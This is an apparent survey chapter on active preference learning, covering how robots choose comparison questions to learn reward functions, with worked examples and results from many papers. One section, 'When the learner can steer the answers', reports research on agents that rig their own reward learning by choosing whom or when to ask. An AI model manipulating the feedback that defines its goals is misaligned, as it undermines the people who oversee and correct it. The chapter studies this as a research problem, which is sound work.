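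*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea to medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the method picks the comparison that should reveal most about a treatment's effect, rather than about all the weights. This avoids asking clinicians about preferences that don't affect the result. But a method that targets one quantity derived from the weights can also run into the problem that Golovin and colleagues found, where questions are valuable only in combination.

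Random selection is a common baseline in work on language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares it with other methods, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether selecting uncertain examples consistently outperforms random selection with the same budget.

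## Picking the comparison that most improves behaviour

Information gain counts all facts about the owner's weights equally, even those that never affect what the robot does. Suppose the mug robot has a third feature, distance from an apple. The owner's weight on it is +1 (keep the mug away from apples) or −1 (bring it close), and both are equally likely whether the owner is careful or hurried. There will never be an apple on this owner's table, but in a simulator the robot can show two plans that match in clearance and speed and pass an apple at distances four units apart. The owner's rewards for them differ by 4, so asking which plan the owner prefers yields 0.870 bits, the same as {a, b}.

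Once the owner has answered "a" to {a, b}, repeating that question has an information gain of only 0.090 bits, while the apple question still has 0.870, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about the apple next. But the expected reward of the robot's best plan stays at 3.93 whatever the owner says about apples. If there were ten irrelevant features like this one, the robot could waste ten questions on them.

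APRIL's expected utility of selection included the reward of the behaviour being shown. Later criteria score a question by how much the answer should improve what the robot does afterwards.

### Maximum regret

Very different weights can produce the same behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the driving simulator and compared each with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

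They therefore measure mistakes by regret, the loss from acting on the wrong weights. In their version, each path P has a cost c(P, w) instead of a reward, and the regret of P for a person with weights w′ is

c(P, w′) / (cost of the best path for w′)

A value of 1.2 means that the path costs this person 20% more than their best one. To choose a question, the robot takes two candidate weight vectors, finds the best path for each, and works out how bad each path would be for the other candidate. In terms of rewards, with ξ_w as the best trajectory for w, the score is

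b(w) b(w′) · [R_w(ξ_w) − R_w(ξ_w′) + R_w′(ξ_w′) − R_w′(ξ_w)]

The robot shows the two trajectories from the highest-scoring pair. Because the score includes the beliefs b(w) and b(w′), the robot avoids picking two candidates that disagree badly but that it has nearly ruled out.

The mug robot now has four possible owners, each with probability 0.25. A careful and a hurried owner would each lose 4 if they got the other's plan, so that pair scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.5, and the robot asks about {a, b}. Two careful owners who differ only about apples have the same best plan on this table, so their pair scores 0 and the robot never asks about the apple.

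Wilde and colleagues compared this criterion with information gain on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per run and 200 runs per task. Two tasks involved driving, one with four features and one with more. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a building where the user had marked 18 areas as good or bad for robot traffic. A path error of 0.05 means the learned path was 5% worse than the best one.

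| Task | Information gain | Maximum regret | Chance of a correct answer (information gain / maximum regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | path error about equal by the end | path error falls sooner | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Driving, more features | median path error about 0.05 after 10 questions | mean and median close to 0 after 8 | 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | mean path error about 0.15 after 8 questions | nearly every run solved after 5 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

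On the first task, information gain produced more accurate weights than maximum regret, but the car drove no better. On the third task, both criteria produced equally inaccurate weights, but maximum regret led to good paths much sooner.

The questions were also at least as easy to answer, although the formula doesn't include difficulty. Two plans with high regret differ a lot in reward, and people rarely get such questions wrong. The robot used a crude model of the user, which assumed 85% of answers would be correct however similar the paths were, while the simulated users followed the Bradley–Terry formula. This mismatch makes the result more convincing than if the robot's model had been exactly right, but no real people took part.

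The main drawback is that the robot needs the best trajectory for every candidate weight vector. Wilde and colleagues computed trajectories for 200 weight vectors in advance, which is feasible for a short drive but not for a task where each best trajectory takes hours of reinforcement learning.

### Treating equivalent rewards as one

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid that computation and let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two reward functions agree in the relevant way. The robot then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from its belief should agree most:

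score(Q) = Σ_q P(q | Q) · E[f(w, w′) | Q, q]

As with information gain, Bayes' rule turns this into an expression that the robot can compute from its current belief:

score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)]

For the mug, let f be 0 if two owners have the same best plan and −1 if they don't. Before any question, two random owners have different best plans half the time, so the average of f is −0.5. The apple question doesn't change this average, {a, c} raises it to −0.21, and {a, b} raises it to −0.035. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated belief in w, which rewards certainty about the weights whether or not they affect behaviour.

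Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. The first measures whether each reward function predicts the choices that the other would produce. The second is EPIC, an existing measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences which can't change the best policy. The third compares the probabilities that two reward functions give to a fixed set of trajectories, and so roughly compares how they rank those trajectories.

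All three can be based on the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions come from a different one. In one test, the questions were about a simulated Sawyer arm feeding a patient, but the reward function was for a different robot arm, the Jaco. In another, the system learned what makes a good comment from a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied this to a philosophy forum. The new criteria beat information gain in both tests and in an artificial one with 15 features. But the answers were all simulated, and Ellis and colleagues measured how well the learned and true reward functions agreed, not how well a robot performed after training on the learned one.

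They also give a guarantee for greedy selection, which holds if the expected value of f has the adaptive form of diminishing returns that information gain lacks. They don't show that any of their three choices of f meets this condition.

### Learning which policy is better

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) also uses information gain, but measures information about which behaviour is best rather than about the whole reward function. In its introductory example, a robot has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods, and only two routes could be best. Both routes pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks for ratings of only the two foods that differ between the routes.

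The obvious target would be the identity of the best policy, but Lindner and colleagues reject it for two reasons. A probability distribution over every possible policy is usually impossible to compute, and the identity doesn't matter when the leading policies are almost equally good. Their robot works with a short list of candidates instead. It draws a reward function from its belief, finds the best policy for it, and repeats. If G(π) is the total reward that policy π should earn, the robot then takes two steps:

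1. Find the two candidates whose difference in reward is most uncertain: (π₁, π₂) = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′)).
2. Ask the question that reveals most about that difference: Q = argmax IG(Q), where the information is about G(π₁) − G(π₂) instead of w.

On the owner's table, the candidates are plans a and b, and the difference is 4 or −4. The question {a, b} provides 0.870 bits about that difference, and the apple question provides none. With this method, the robot can ask for a rating of a single state or a comparison of two short clips if that would help determine which policy is better, whereas maximum regret requires it to show the two policies themselves.

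The method did only slightly better than ordinary information gain in the driving simulator, but much better in a corridor where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The robot asked for 20 ratings of short clips, and the table shows the regret of the policy it learned.

| How the robot chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
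| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| New method, candidates updated after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| New method, candidates chosen once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by ordinary information gain did no better here than choosing them at random, because it spread them over the whole corridor. The new method began with questions about clips near the start, where the early policies stayed, and moved to clips farther along as the policies improved. It produced much better policies, but not necessarily a more accurate reward function overall.

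Lindner and colleagues also tested the method with neural networks, giving the learner 1,400 simulated comparisons on each of eight standard movement tasks. The method learned faster on average, but did worse than random selection on a few tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah. It also took longer to run than the simpler methods, about 40 hours instead of two or three in the corridor and about 80 hours instead of 20 with neural networks. Using it makes sense only if a person's answers cost more than the extra computing.

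### Work from 2025 and 2026

A similar idea works for demonstration queries. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have the learner classify its planned action in each state as right, nearly right or wrong compared with each alternative. The learner then asks for a demonstration from the state that should reveal most about these classifications. They prove that it eventually finds a reliable policy, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes, because its initial uncertainty is finite and at least one state still offers a minimum amount of information as long as no policy is reliable enough.

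The bound is far too loose for planning. With 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and typical settings for the rest, it allows more than a trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a 100-square grid, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited states needed about 50, each showing a single action.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* measures a treatment's effect as the probability that a patient's outcome on one treatment is preferable to the outcome on another. The test case was a choice between two Parkinson's disease treatments that affect 13 symptoms and side effects. As with the apple, a comparison can score zero even when the answer is hard to predict.

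When the treatments differed mildly, the regret after 80 comparisons was about a quarter of that with ordinary information gain, and about a third of that with a criterion that considered the same patients but tried to predict each preference separately. When the treatments had almost the same effects, all three criteria estimated the difference equally well. The clinician was simulated, and the method treats the estimates of each drug's effects as certain.

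Designers of such criteria must also decide what counts as a good result. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, choose comparisons that lead to the recommendation with the best worst-case result, without assigning probabilities to preferences. Their example is an agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The best questions changed when they minimised worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case value.

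### When an irrelevant preference becomes relevant

The apple question is useless only because the owner's table will never have an apple on it. Suppose a share p of the tables where the robot will work have apples, and on those tables it must choose whether to pass 0 or 4 units away. An answer about apples would improve its expected reward by 1.93 on those tables, or by 1.93p averaged over all tables. The question {a, b} is still better to ask first. But after the answer "a", asking it again can't improve the robot's next choice, because another "a" would confirm the plan and a "b" would return the belief to 50%, which gives no reason to switch. If even one table in a hundred has an apple, the apple question improves expected reward by about 0.019, so it is the better second question.

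*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how a learner can miss such a preference. Alice is writing a reward function for a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the penalties for price and stopovers until the program picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop, from a training list. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because this made no difference to the program's choice. On the next list, the program buys a cheap overnight flight.

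Their method builds on inverse reward design, which treats the designer's reward function as evidence only about which behaviour is good in the training situation. That prevents the program from trusting a zero penalty for overnight flights, but it doesn't reveal the right penalty. The active version therefore asks Alice to choose between reward functions by looking at the behaviour they produce. If w is one of the reward functions in the question Q and r is her true reward, then

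P(Alice picks w | r, Q) ∝ exp(β · expected r of the behaviour that w produces)

In the example, one reward function would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Both are worse than the $7 flight, but her choice of the $8 flight shows she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. A criterion that counted only behaviour on the training list would give this question no value, because the program already picks the right flight there. Mindermann and colleagues select questions by information gain about the true reward and judge the method by regret in new situations.

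They tested it with 20 questions on flight lists and on a grid of hot and cold objects, and averaged the regret over 100 new situations. After about five questions, even random small sets of reward functions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the sets by information gain improved the results substantially. In another version, the designer sets the weight on one feature while the program fixes the rest. This also worked when the true reward depended on combinations of features that no question mentioned. The designer in these tests was simulated. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training.

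Perfect weights would give the best behaviour everywhere, but a robot that can ask only ten or twenty questions won't learn them, so accuracy about the weights still isn't the better goal in general. Wilde and colleagues found that the path error in one traffic scene had a correlation of 0.92 with bad driving in five others, while the weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. With more driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted behaviour elsewhere, because each feature described one part of the building, and a route through other rooms depended on weights that the first route hadn't tested.

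How much the two goals differ depends on the range of situations the robot will face. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, learning about regret worked much better than learning about the reward when the robot always began in one of two places, but the two worked about equally well when it could begin anywhere. Lindner and colleagues assume a single environment, and warn that their method may be a poor choice for learning a reward function that has to work elsewhere. They suggest aiming for good behaviour across a distribution of environments. Ellis and colleagues' f can already do this if the designer knows roughly what the robot will encounter. Even so, because it concentrates on common cases, the Parkinson's method may learn less accurate preferences for groups of patients who are rare in the target population.

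### When the learner can steer the answers

The robots above mostly learn a reward function first and act on it later. A robot that does both at once, and whose success depends on the reward function it ends up with, may gain from influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is the easier way to a high reward, since a successful banker gets 10 and a successful doctor gets 1. Whether the child can cheat by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

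| The parents' answers | What the choice of parent does | Armstrong and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | Nothing: either parent reveals the same fact | uninfluenceable |
| Each says either, independently, with equal probability | May change the answer, but not the odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | riggable |

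In the last case, the child asks the mother. It would ask her even if doing so lost it an extra point whichever career it ended up with, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. The child would then be giving up reward under both goals for an answer it could already predict.

They reproduced such behaviour on a small grid, where a simulated agent had to walk to a parent to ask. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to hear it before collecting the money, although going straight to the money would have been better. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without asking, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it went for the money and expected a score of 4.9. Its actual score was −0.1 under the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it.

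Bayesian updating rules this out if the reward function is a fixed fact about the world and actions can only reveal it. Let μ be a possible state of the world and h everything the learner has done and observed. The belief in a reward function R is then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

and its expected value after the next answer equals its value now, whichever question the learner asks. The mug robot meets this condition if its model of the owner is right. After {a, b}, its belief in "careful" is equally likely to be 0.982 or 0.018, and the average is 0.5, the same as before. Even if hurried owners were much easier to please, no choice of question could make the robot expect to find that it has one.

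The protection fails if the answer defines the reward instead of providing evidence about it. Suppose the robot adopts whatever its owner said last, and hurried owners are easier to please. It could benefit from asking at eight in the morning, when even a careful owner is late for work. A Bayesian robot that knew about the morning rush would learn little from "b" at that hour, since both kinds of owner would probably say it. If its model left out the rush, the same answer would wrongly convince it that the owner was hurried. The robot would see no advantage in asking early, so it wouldn't plan to, but training that reinforced high-scoring habits could still teach it to ask in the morning.

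Being unriggable is not enough either. In the table's middle case, the simulated agent asked the father because he was closer, and it expected to score 5.2. But the parents disagreed half the time, so if the mother's answer was correct, the agent actually scored 2.45.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to the answer the learner would have received if it had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother. The agent then had no reason to avoid her or to prefer the father, and it skipped the walk to her when it already knew what she would say. A household robot could similarly try to satisfy the preferences its owner would have expressed in a standard interview held before the robot arrived. It could still ask questions, but only to work out what the owner would have said then.

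This is hard to reconcile with letting people correct a robot as it works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that an agent should keep updating its reward function as it interacts with its designer, since nobody can specify a good one in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. They add that if nobody can influence the process, its designers must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking.

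## Where candidate questions come from

A selection criterion can only rank the candidate questions it is given. The robot can draw these candidates at random or build them by optimisation, and the method affects how long the person waits for each question and how useful the best candidate is.

### Random pools and questions built from scratch

The simplest source is a pool of candidates generated in advance. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories for each task by feeding random control inputs into a simulator, then reused the pool for every question. The robot only has to store the difference in features, d, for each pair, so it can score the whole pool with simple arithmetic. Scoring time grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

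Random inputs rarely produce good behaviour. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that a robot can still learn the true reward from comparisons between poor trajectories if the pairs cover the feature space well. For example, two clumsy drives can differ in how far the car strays from its lane. Rare events are a bigger problem. If one random run in 1,000 gets a ball into a basket, about 1,000 of 500,000 random pairs will contain exactly one success. If only one run in a million does, the robot can expect one such pair.

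The alternative is query synthesis, in which the robot treats the starting state and both sequences of controls as unknowns and adjusts them step by step to raise the question's score. This can produce pairs of trajectories that are missing from a pool, and it did better than a sampled set in Sadigh's driving tests. But the search space is large: for an arm with seven joints and 19 time steps, the two trajectories alone involve 2 × 7 × 19 = 266 numbers.

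The search can also stop at a poor local optimum. Biyik and colleagues blame this for the weak results of synthesis in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket. In both, the robot learned less per question than when it chose questions from a pool in batches of ten. The table shows the average time, in seconds, to produce one question.

| Task | Synthesis, Bıyık and Sadigh | Batches of ten from a pool, Bıyık and Sadigh | Synthesis, Biyik and colleagues |
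|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 |
| Spacecraft landing | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 |
| Fetch arm | not tested | not tested | too slow to complete |

In the 2024 tests, batches took about 3 to 4 seconds per question. Biyik and colleagues had already shortened their tasks to make synthesis feasible. They also mention an earlier study in which participants complained that the robot was slow to produce questions.

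These figures overstate what batching saves by itself, because the faster method also replaced synthesis with a pool. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that choosing one question at a time from a pool would still be slow, because the robot would have to draw new samples of w and score all the candidates again after every answer.

### Choosing ten questions at once

With a batch, the robot does this work once for every ten questions. In Bıyık and Sadigh's user study, ten people each answered 150 questions per task. At the speeds in the table, synthesising 150 driving questions would take 3.3 hours, while choosing them in batches would take about 14 minutes. People who have the same preferences can also answer different questions from a batch at the same time.

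The drawback is that the robot chooses all ten questions before it hears any answers. If it takes the ten highest-scoring questions, it usually gets near-duplicates, because small changes to a question barely change its score. Suppose the mug robot needs a batch of two questions. Its owner is either careful or hurried, and either likes or dislikes having the mug near apples, with all four combinations equally likely.

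| Question | Difference in clearance, speed and distance from apple | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plan a or plan b | (4, −4, 0) | 0.870 bits |
| 2: slight variations on a and b | (3.8, −3.8, 0) | 0.848 bits |
| 3: two plans that differ only near the apple | (0, 0, 3) | 0.725 bits |

Questions 1 and 2 have the highest scores, but together they provide only 0.96 bits, because the answer to question 1 nearly always predicts the answer to question 2. Questions 1 and 3 together provide 1.59 bits.

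Scoring every possible batch would avoid this mistake, but there are far too many. Even after the robot cuts the pool to the 200 best questions, there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of them. At a million batches per second, scoring them all would take about 700 years.

Successive elimination is a fast approximation. The robot finds the two questions whose feature differences are closest, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain. In the example, questions 1 and 2 are closest, so the robot discards question 2, which has the lower score.

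A determinantal point process (DPP) balances score and variety in a single formula. It is a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, adapted it to active learning. In the version for comparisons, the robot builds a table L with one row and one column for each question:

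Lᵢⱼ = sᵢ sⱼ exp(−‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here sᵢ is the information gain of question i, and σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of its part of the table. For two questions, this is

s₁² s₂² (1 − exp(−‖d₁ − d₂‖² / σ²))

The last factor is zero for identical questions and approaches 1 as they become less similar. With σ = 1, questions 1 and 2 get 0.042, and questions 1 and 3 get 0.397. Finding the most probable set of ten exactly is intractable, so the robot approximates it by adding one question at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most.

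Biyik and colleagues tested the methods with 100 random reward functions on each of five tasks, using simulated users who made no mistakes. The DPP method learned significantly faster than all the other batch methods on four tasks. On the fifth, landing a spacecraft, successive elimination was best. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions was the worst method overall. Methods that grouped the candidates into ten clusters and took one question from each fell in between.

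#### What a batch costs in questions

On a simple linear system where synthesis worked well, Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing questions one at a time needed the fewest answers. They also proved a guarantee for batches of b questions, which requires b times as many questions as Sadigh's bound for volume removal. In the earlier example of a 95% guarantee, batches of ten raise the number of questions from 30 to 300. That figure is very pessimistic because they assumed in the proof that the robot learns only from the best question in each batch.

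When Biyik and colleagues compared learning during the first four minutes, the batch method was clearly ahead of synthesis on every task. Four minutes is enough to synthesise about six driving questions or choose about 80 in batches. The batch method also beat random selection. In the user study, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing.

Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches of questions and making them larger as the robot learns, because early answers change its belief most.

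### Calculating a question directly

Synthesis is much easier when each option is a short list of settings instead of a long sequence of controls. For example, an engineer tuning a mobile robot must choose its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it corrects its errors. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) presents Info-Synth, a method that calculates most of the question with formulas.

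It uses a different model of preferences. Under a linear reward, more clearance is always better or always worse. Here the person has a favourite point w in the space of settings, and prefers options closer to it. Let D_A and D_B be the squared distances of options A and B from that favourite. Then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²))

The constant σ₀ measures how noisy the person's judgements are. The square root in the denominator comes from an assumption that people judge an option less precisely the further it is from their favourite. With σ₀ = 0.2:

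| Pair | D_A | D_B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option clearly closer | 1 | 4 | 0.974 |
| Nearly equal | 1 | 1.1 | 0.583 |
| Both far away | 100 | 103 | 0.526 |

In both the first and last rows, the squared distances differ by 3, so a Bradley–Terry model based on squared distance would treat the two questions as equally easy.

Nadagouda and colleagues motivate the formula by saying that people answer unreliably when options are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar. The formula only partly matches this, because it predicts the most confident answer possible when one option is the person's favourite and the other is very far away. Under the formula, dissimilar options make answers unreliable only when both are far from the favourite.

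To find a good question, Info-Synth approximates the robot's belief about w with a multidimensional bell curve. It then works through the two parts of information gain, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty:

1. It places the midpoint between the options at the belief's mean. For every possible favourite on one side of the mean, there is an equally likely one on the other side that reverses the answer, so each answer has a probability of exactly 0.5.
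2. It places the options along the direction in which the belief varies most. Possible favourites then tend to lie well to one side or the other, which makes the person's answer more certain.
3. It searches for the best distance r from the mean to each option. If r is too small, the options are nearly identical, and if it is too large, both are far from any likely favourite.

A rough value for r is the square root of the total variance. Suppose a robot is learning someone's favourite clearance and speed, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Its best guess is 5 for both, with a standard deviation of 3 for clearance and 1 for speed. Then r ≈ √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2, so the robot offers clearances of 1.8 and 8.2, both at speed 5. If later answers leave the best guess at 5 but reduce the standard deviation for clearance to 0.5, speed becomes the more uncertain setting and r falls to about 1.1. The robot then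 offers speeds of 3.9 and 6.1, both with a clearance of 5.

The derivation handles the two parts of information gain one after the other, so it doesn't guarantee the best question. In tests on synthetic data, Info-Synth beat random questions and an earlier synthesis method by Chumbalov and others. The two synthesis methods performed about equally well when σ₀ was 0.001, but Info-Synth was clearly better when σ₀ was 0.1. The comparison favoured Info-Synth because the older method assumes a different response model. In experiments on tuning a simulated wheeled robot, Info-Synth always had the lowest tracking error, though choosing from a pool by information gain sometimes came close.

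Some tasks only allow options from a fixed set, such as existing summaries of a text. Replacing each ideal option with its nearest neighbour in the set can spoil the question, since the new pair may point in a different direction or have the wrong midpoint. Nadagouda and colleagues look for pairs that match the ideal question as a whole, then calculate the exact information gain for that shortlist. With 100 points in ten dimensions, this method did as well as searching every pair and took less time, while a method based on nearest neighbours stopped improving. On human judgements of Reddit summaries, a version that needed less computation was about as accurate as the full search, but that test involved only one user.

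### Changing the scene as well as the behaviour

A robot can also get candidates from its own belief. In *CRED*, an information-gain method mentioned earlier, the robot works out what the best behaviour would be if a particular guess about the person were right. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this counterfactual reasoning. The robot samples weight vectors from its belief, keeps a few that point in very different directions, plans the best trajectory for each, and then scores every pair. Ten weight vectors give only 45 pairs, and both trajectories in each pair are sensible for someone the robot might be working for. The baseline in Sadigh's driving tests was similar, but had only one pair to choose from.

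The scene limits what a pair of trajectories can reveal. If there is no apple on the table, no pair can show whether the owner cares about apples. CRED therefore also redesigns the scene in simulation, much as Amin and Singh's learner designed new mazes. An outer search proposes a scene, and the counterfactual step finds the best question within it. Each scene requires a new set of plans, so CRED can't try every scene. It fits a statistical model to the scenes it has tried and uses it to predict the information gain of untried scenes, with a margin of error. It then tries the scene with the highest optimistic estimate.

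Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on three tasks. The robot could vary the wind in a spacecraft landing, the positions of objects on a table, and the surfaces of streets on a delivery route. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the true and learned rewards, which reached 0.998 on the landing task, 0.979 on the table task and 0.906 on the delivery task. Removing either the counterfactual step or the scene design lowered the final accuracy or slowed learning. Random scenes also did worse than designed ones in nearly every comparison. The exception was the delivery task, where random trajectories in random scenes did about as well as CRED.

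People found those random trajectories harder to judge. In a study, 25 participants each answered six questions per task with each method. Tung and colleagues told them what to prefer, such as keeping a coffee cup away from electronics, so there was a known reward to compare with. The table gives medians.

| | CRED | Random trajectories in random scenes | Exploring around the current best guess |
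|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant except for its lead over random trajectories in tabletop accuracy. The results suggest that simulated users can make a random pool look better than it is, because they judge aimless motion as easily as purposeful motion. The study doesn't show how well CRED learns preferences people already have. Tung and colleagues also list the heavy computation required by CRED's nested search as a limitation.

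### When the robot can't predict what it is showing

All these methods assume that the robot knows the features of a trajectory before the person sees it. But an exoskeleton has to try its settings to find out how they affect outcomes such as the energy its wearer uses, because the effects depend on the wearer's body. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) therefore has the robot learn two models together. A forward model predicts outcomes from settings, and an inverse model infers the person's reward from their preferences between outcomes. Each question compares a new setting with the previous one, so it requires only one new trial.

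Ordinary information gain would pick the setting whose predicted outcome makes the most informative comparison. If the forward model is wrong, the wearer experiences some other outcome, and their answer may reveal little. Park and Collins's alternative, Boundary Lookahead, works as follows:

1. The robot draws at least 4,000 random settings and predicts the outcome of each.
2. It selects 32 targets. These are settings for which a comparison with the previous setting should be informative and further trials could improve the predicted outcome.
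3. It makes a shortlist of up to 24 settings to try next, including a few with very uncertain outcomes and a few chosen at random.
4. For each one, it imagines both possible answers, updates both models, and calculates how much there would still be to learn from the targets.
5. It asks about the setting that is expected to reduce this amount most.

If U is the average information gain still available from the targets, the score of a setting τ is

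score(τ) = U now − expected U after trying τ

A setting can therefore score well because the answer reveals the person's preferences, because the trial improves predictions near the important comparisons, or both.

Park and Collins tested the rule on 30 simulated users, each with eight outcomes and a nonlinear reward. They counted the questions needed to predict preferences between new pairs of outcomes with 10% error, and assumed each trial takes two minutes.

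| How the robot chose settings | Questions | Time in trials |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Nearly 14 hours is still a long time for a wearer. On a test set without the closest comparisons, though, Boundary Lookahead reached the same error after about 50 questions, or 1.7 hours. It took 1.15 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.78 for information gain, a negligible difference when a trial takes two minutes.

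Information gain lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select comparisons in regions with little data, where the robot's possible reward functions differ mainly because they extrapolate differently. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage, and its forward model was as accurate as one trained on random settings.

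The final behaviour improved less consistently. After 1,000 questions, the two criteria led to about equally good settings when the robot could use the full range. When Park and Collins restricted half the settings in 210 different ways, as new hardware or safety limits might, Boundary Lookahead led to better settings. No one has yet tried the method on real wearers, whose bodies may respond less smoothly than the simulated ones.

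### Showing bad behaviour

Sometimes the most informative question includes behaviour that nobody would want from a real robot. To learn how much delay a passenger would accept to avoid a near miss, a car has to show them a near miss. If no question includes a collision, the car can't learn from the answers whether the weight on collisions is positive or negative. With the usual starting belief, which is symmetric around zero, the average weight on collisions stays at zero, so a car that planned with the average weights would ignore collisions.

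A designer could set that weight by hand, but its size relative to the other weights still matters. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, the simulated trajectories included collisions, and two of the ten participants judged them in unusual ways. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and found them acceptable if the car kept its speed.

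Simulation lets a robot ask such questions without hurting anyone. In Tung and colleagues' study, participants compared paths drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene, and the physical robots moved only after learning had finished. Bıyık and Sadigh warn that safety-critical systems need more research on how to keep the search for questions from trying unsafe inputs. An exoskeleton can't rely on simulation in the same way, because the wearer has to feel each setting. Its designers have to limit the settings it may try, which also restricts what it can learn about behaviour outside that range.

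A simulated accident must also look like an accident. The participant who mistook collisions for near misses judged what they saw on the screen, but the robot treated those answers as evidence about real collisions.

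## How people's answers go wrong

Honest answers can also mislead a robot if its formula for how people answer is wrong. The robot can then ask poor questions and draw false conclusions from the answers.

### Trusting answers too much or too little

So far, the mug robot has correctly assumed that its owner's reliability is β = 1. Suppose the owner is really less consistent, with β = 0.25. Plans a and b differ by 4 in reward for either kind of owner, so this owner picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, while the robot assumes a probability of 0.982. The table shows what the robot concludes if the owner picks b.

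| Owner's answers to {a, b} | Belief in "hurried" if the robot assumes β = 1 | Correct belief, using β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| "b" | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| "b" twice | 0.9997 | 0.881 |
| "b" three times | 0.999994 | 0.953 |

A robot that stops asking once it is 95% sure would stop after one answer. It would estimate its chance of being wrong at less than 2%, but the actual chance would be 27%. With the right value of β, it would keep asking until one answer had come up three more times than the other, and it would be wrong about 5% of the time. The robot also overestimates how much it will learn from its questions. It expects 0.870 bits from {a, b}, but an answer from this owner provides only 0.160 bits.

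The robot can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how reliable the owner's answers are, which wastes questions. If it assumes β = 0.25 and the owner's real value is 1, it needs four matching answers to reach the confidence that one should have given it. Akrour and colleagues' grid experiment showed that underestimating the user can also lead to more mistakes.

In this example, a robot that keeps asking will eventually find out which owner it has, whatever β it assumes, because the owner picks the better plan more than half the time. But more questions may not help if people's mistakes follow a pattern the model leaves out.

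### Attention to only some features

People may overlook part of what a robot shows them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues allow for this by giving each feature its own reliability:

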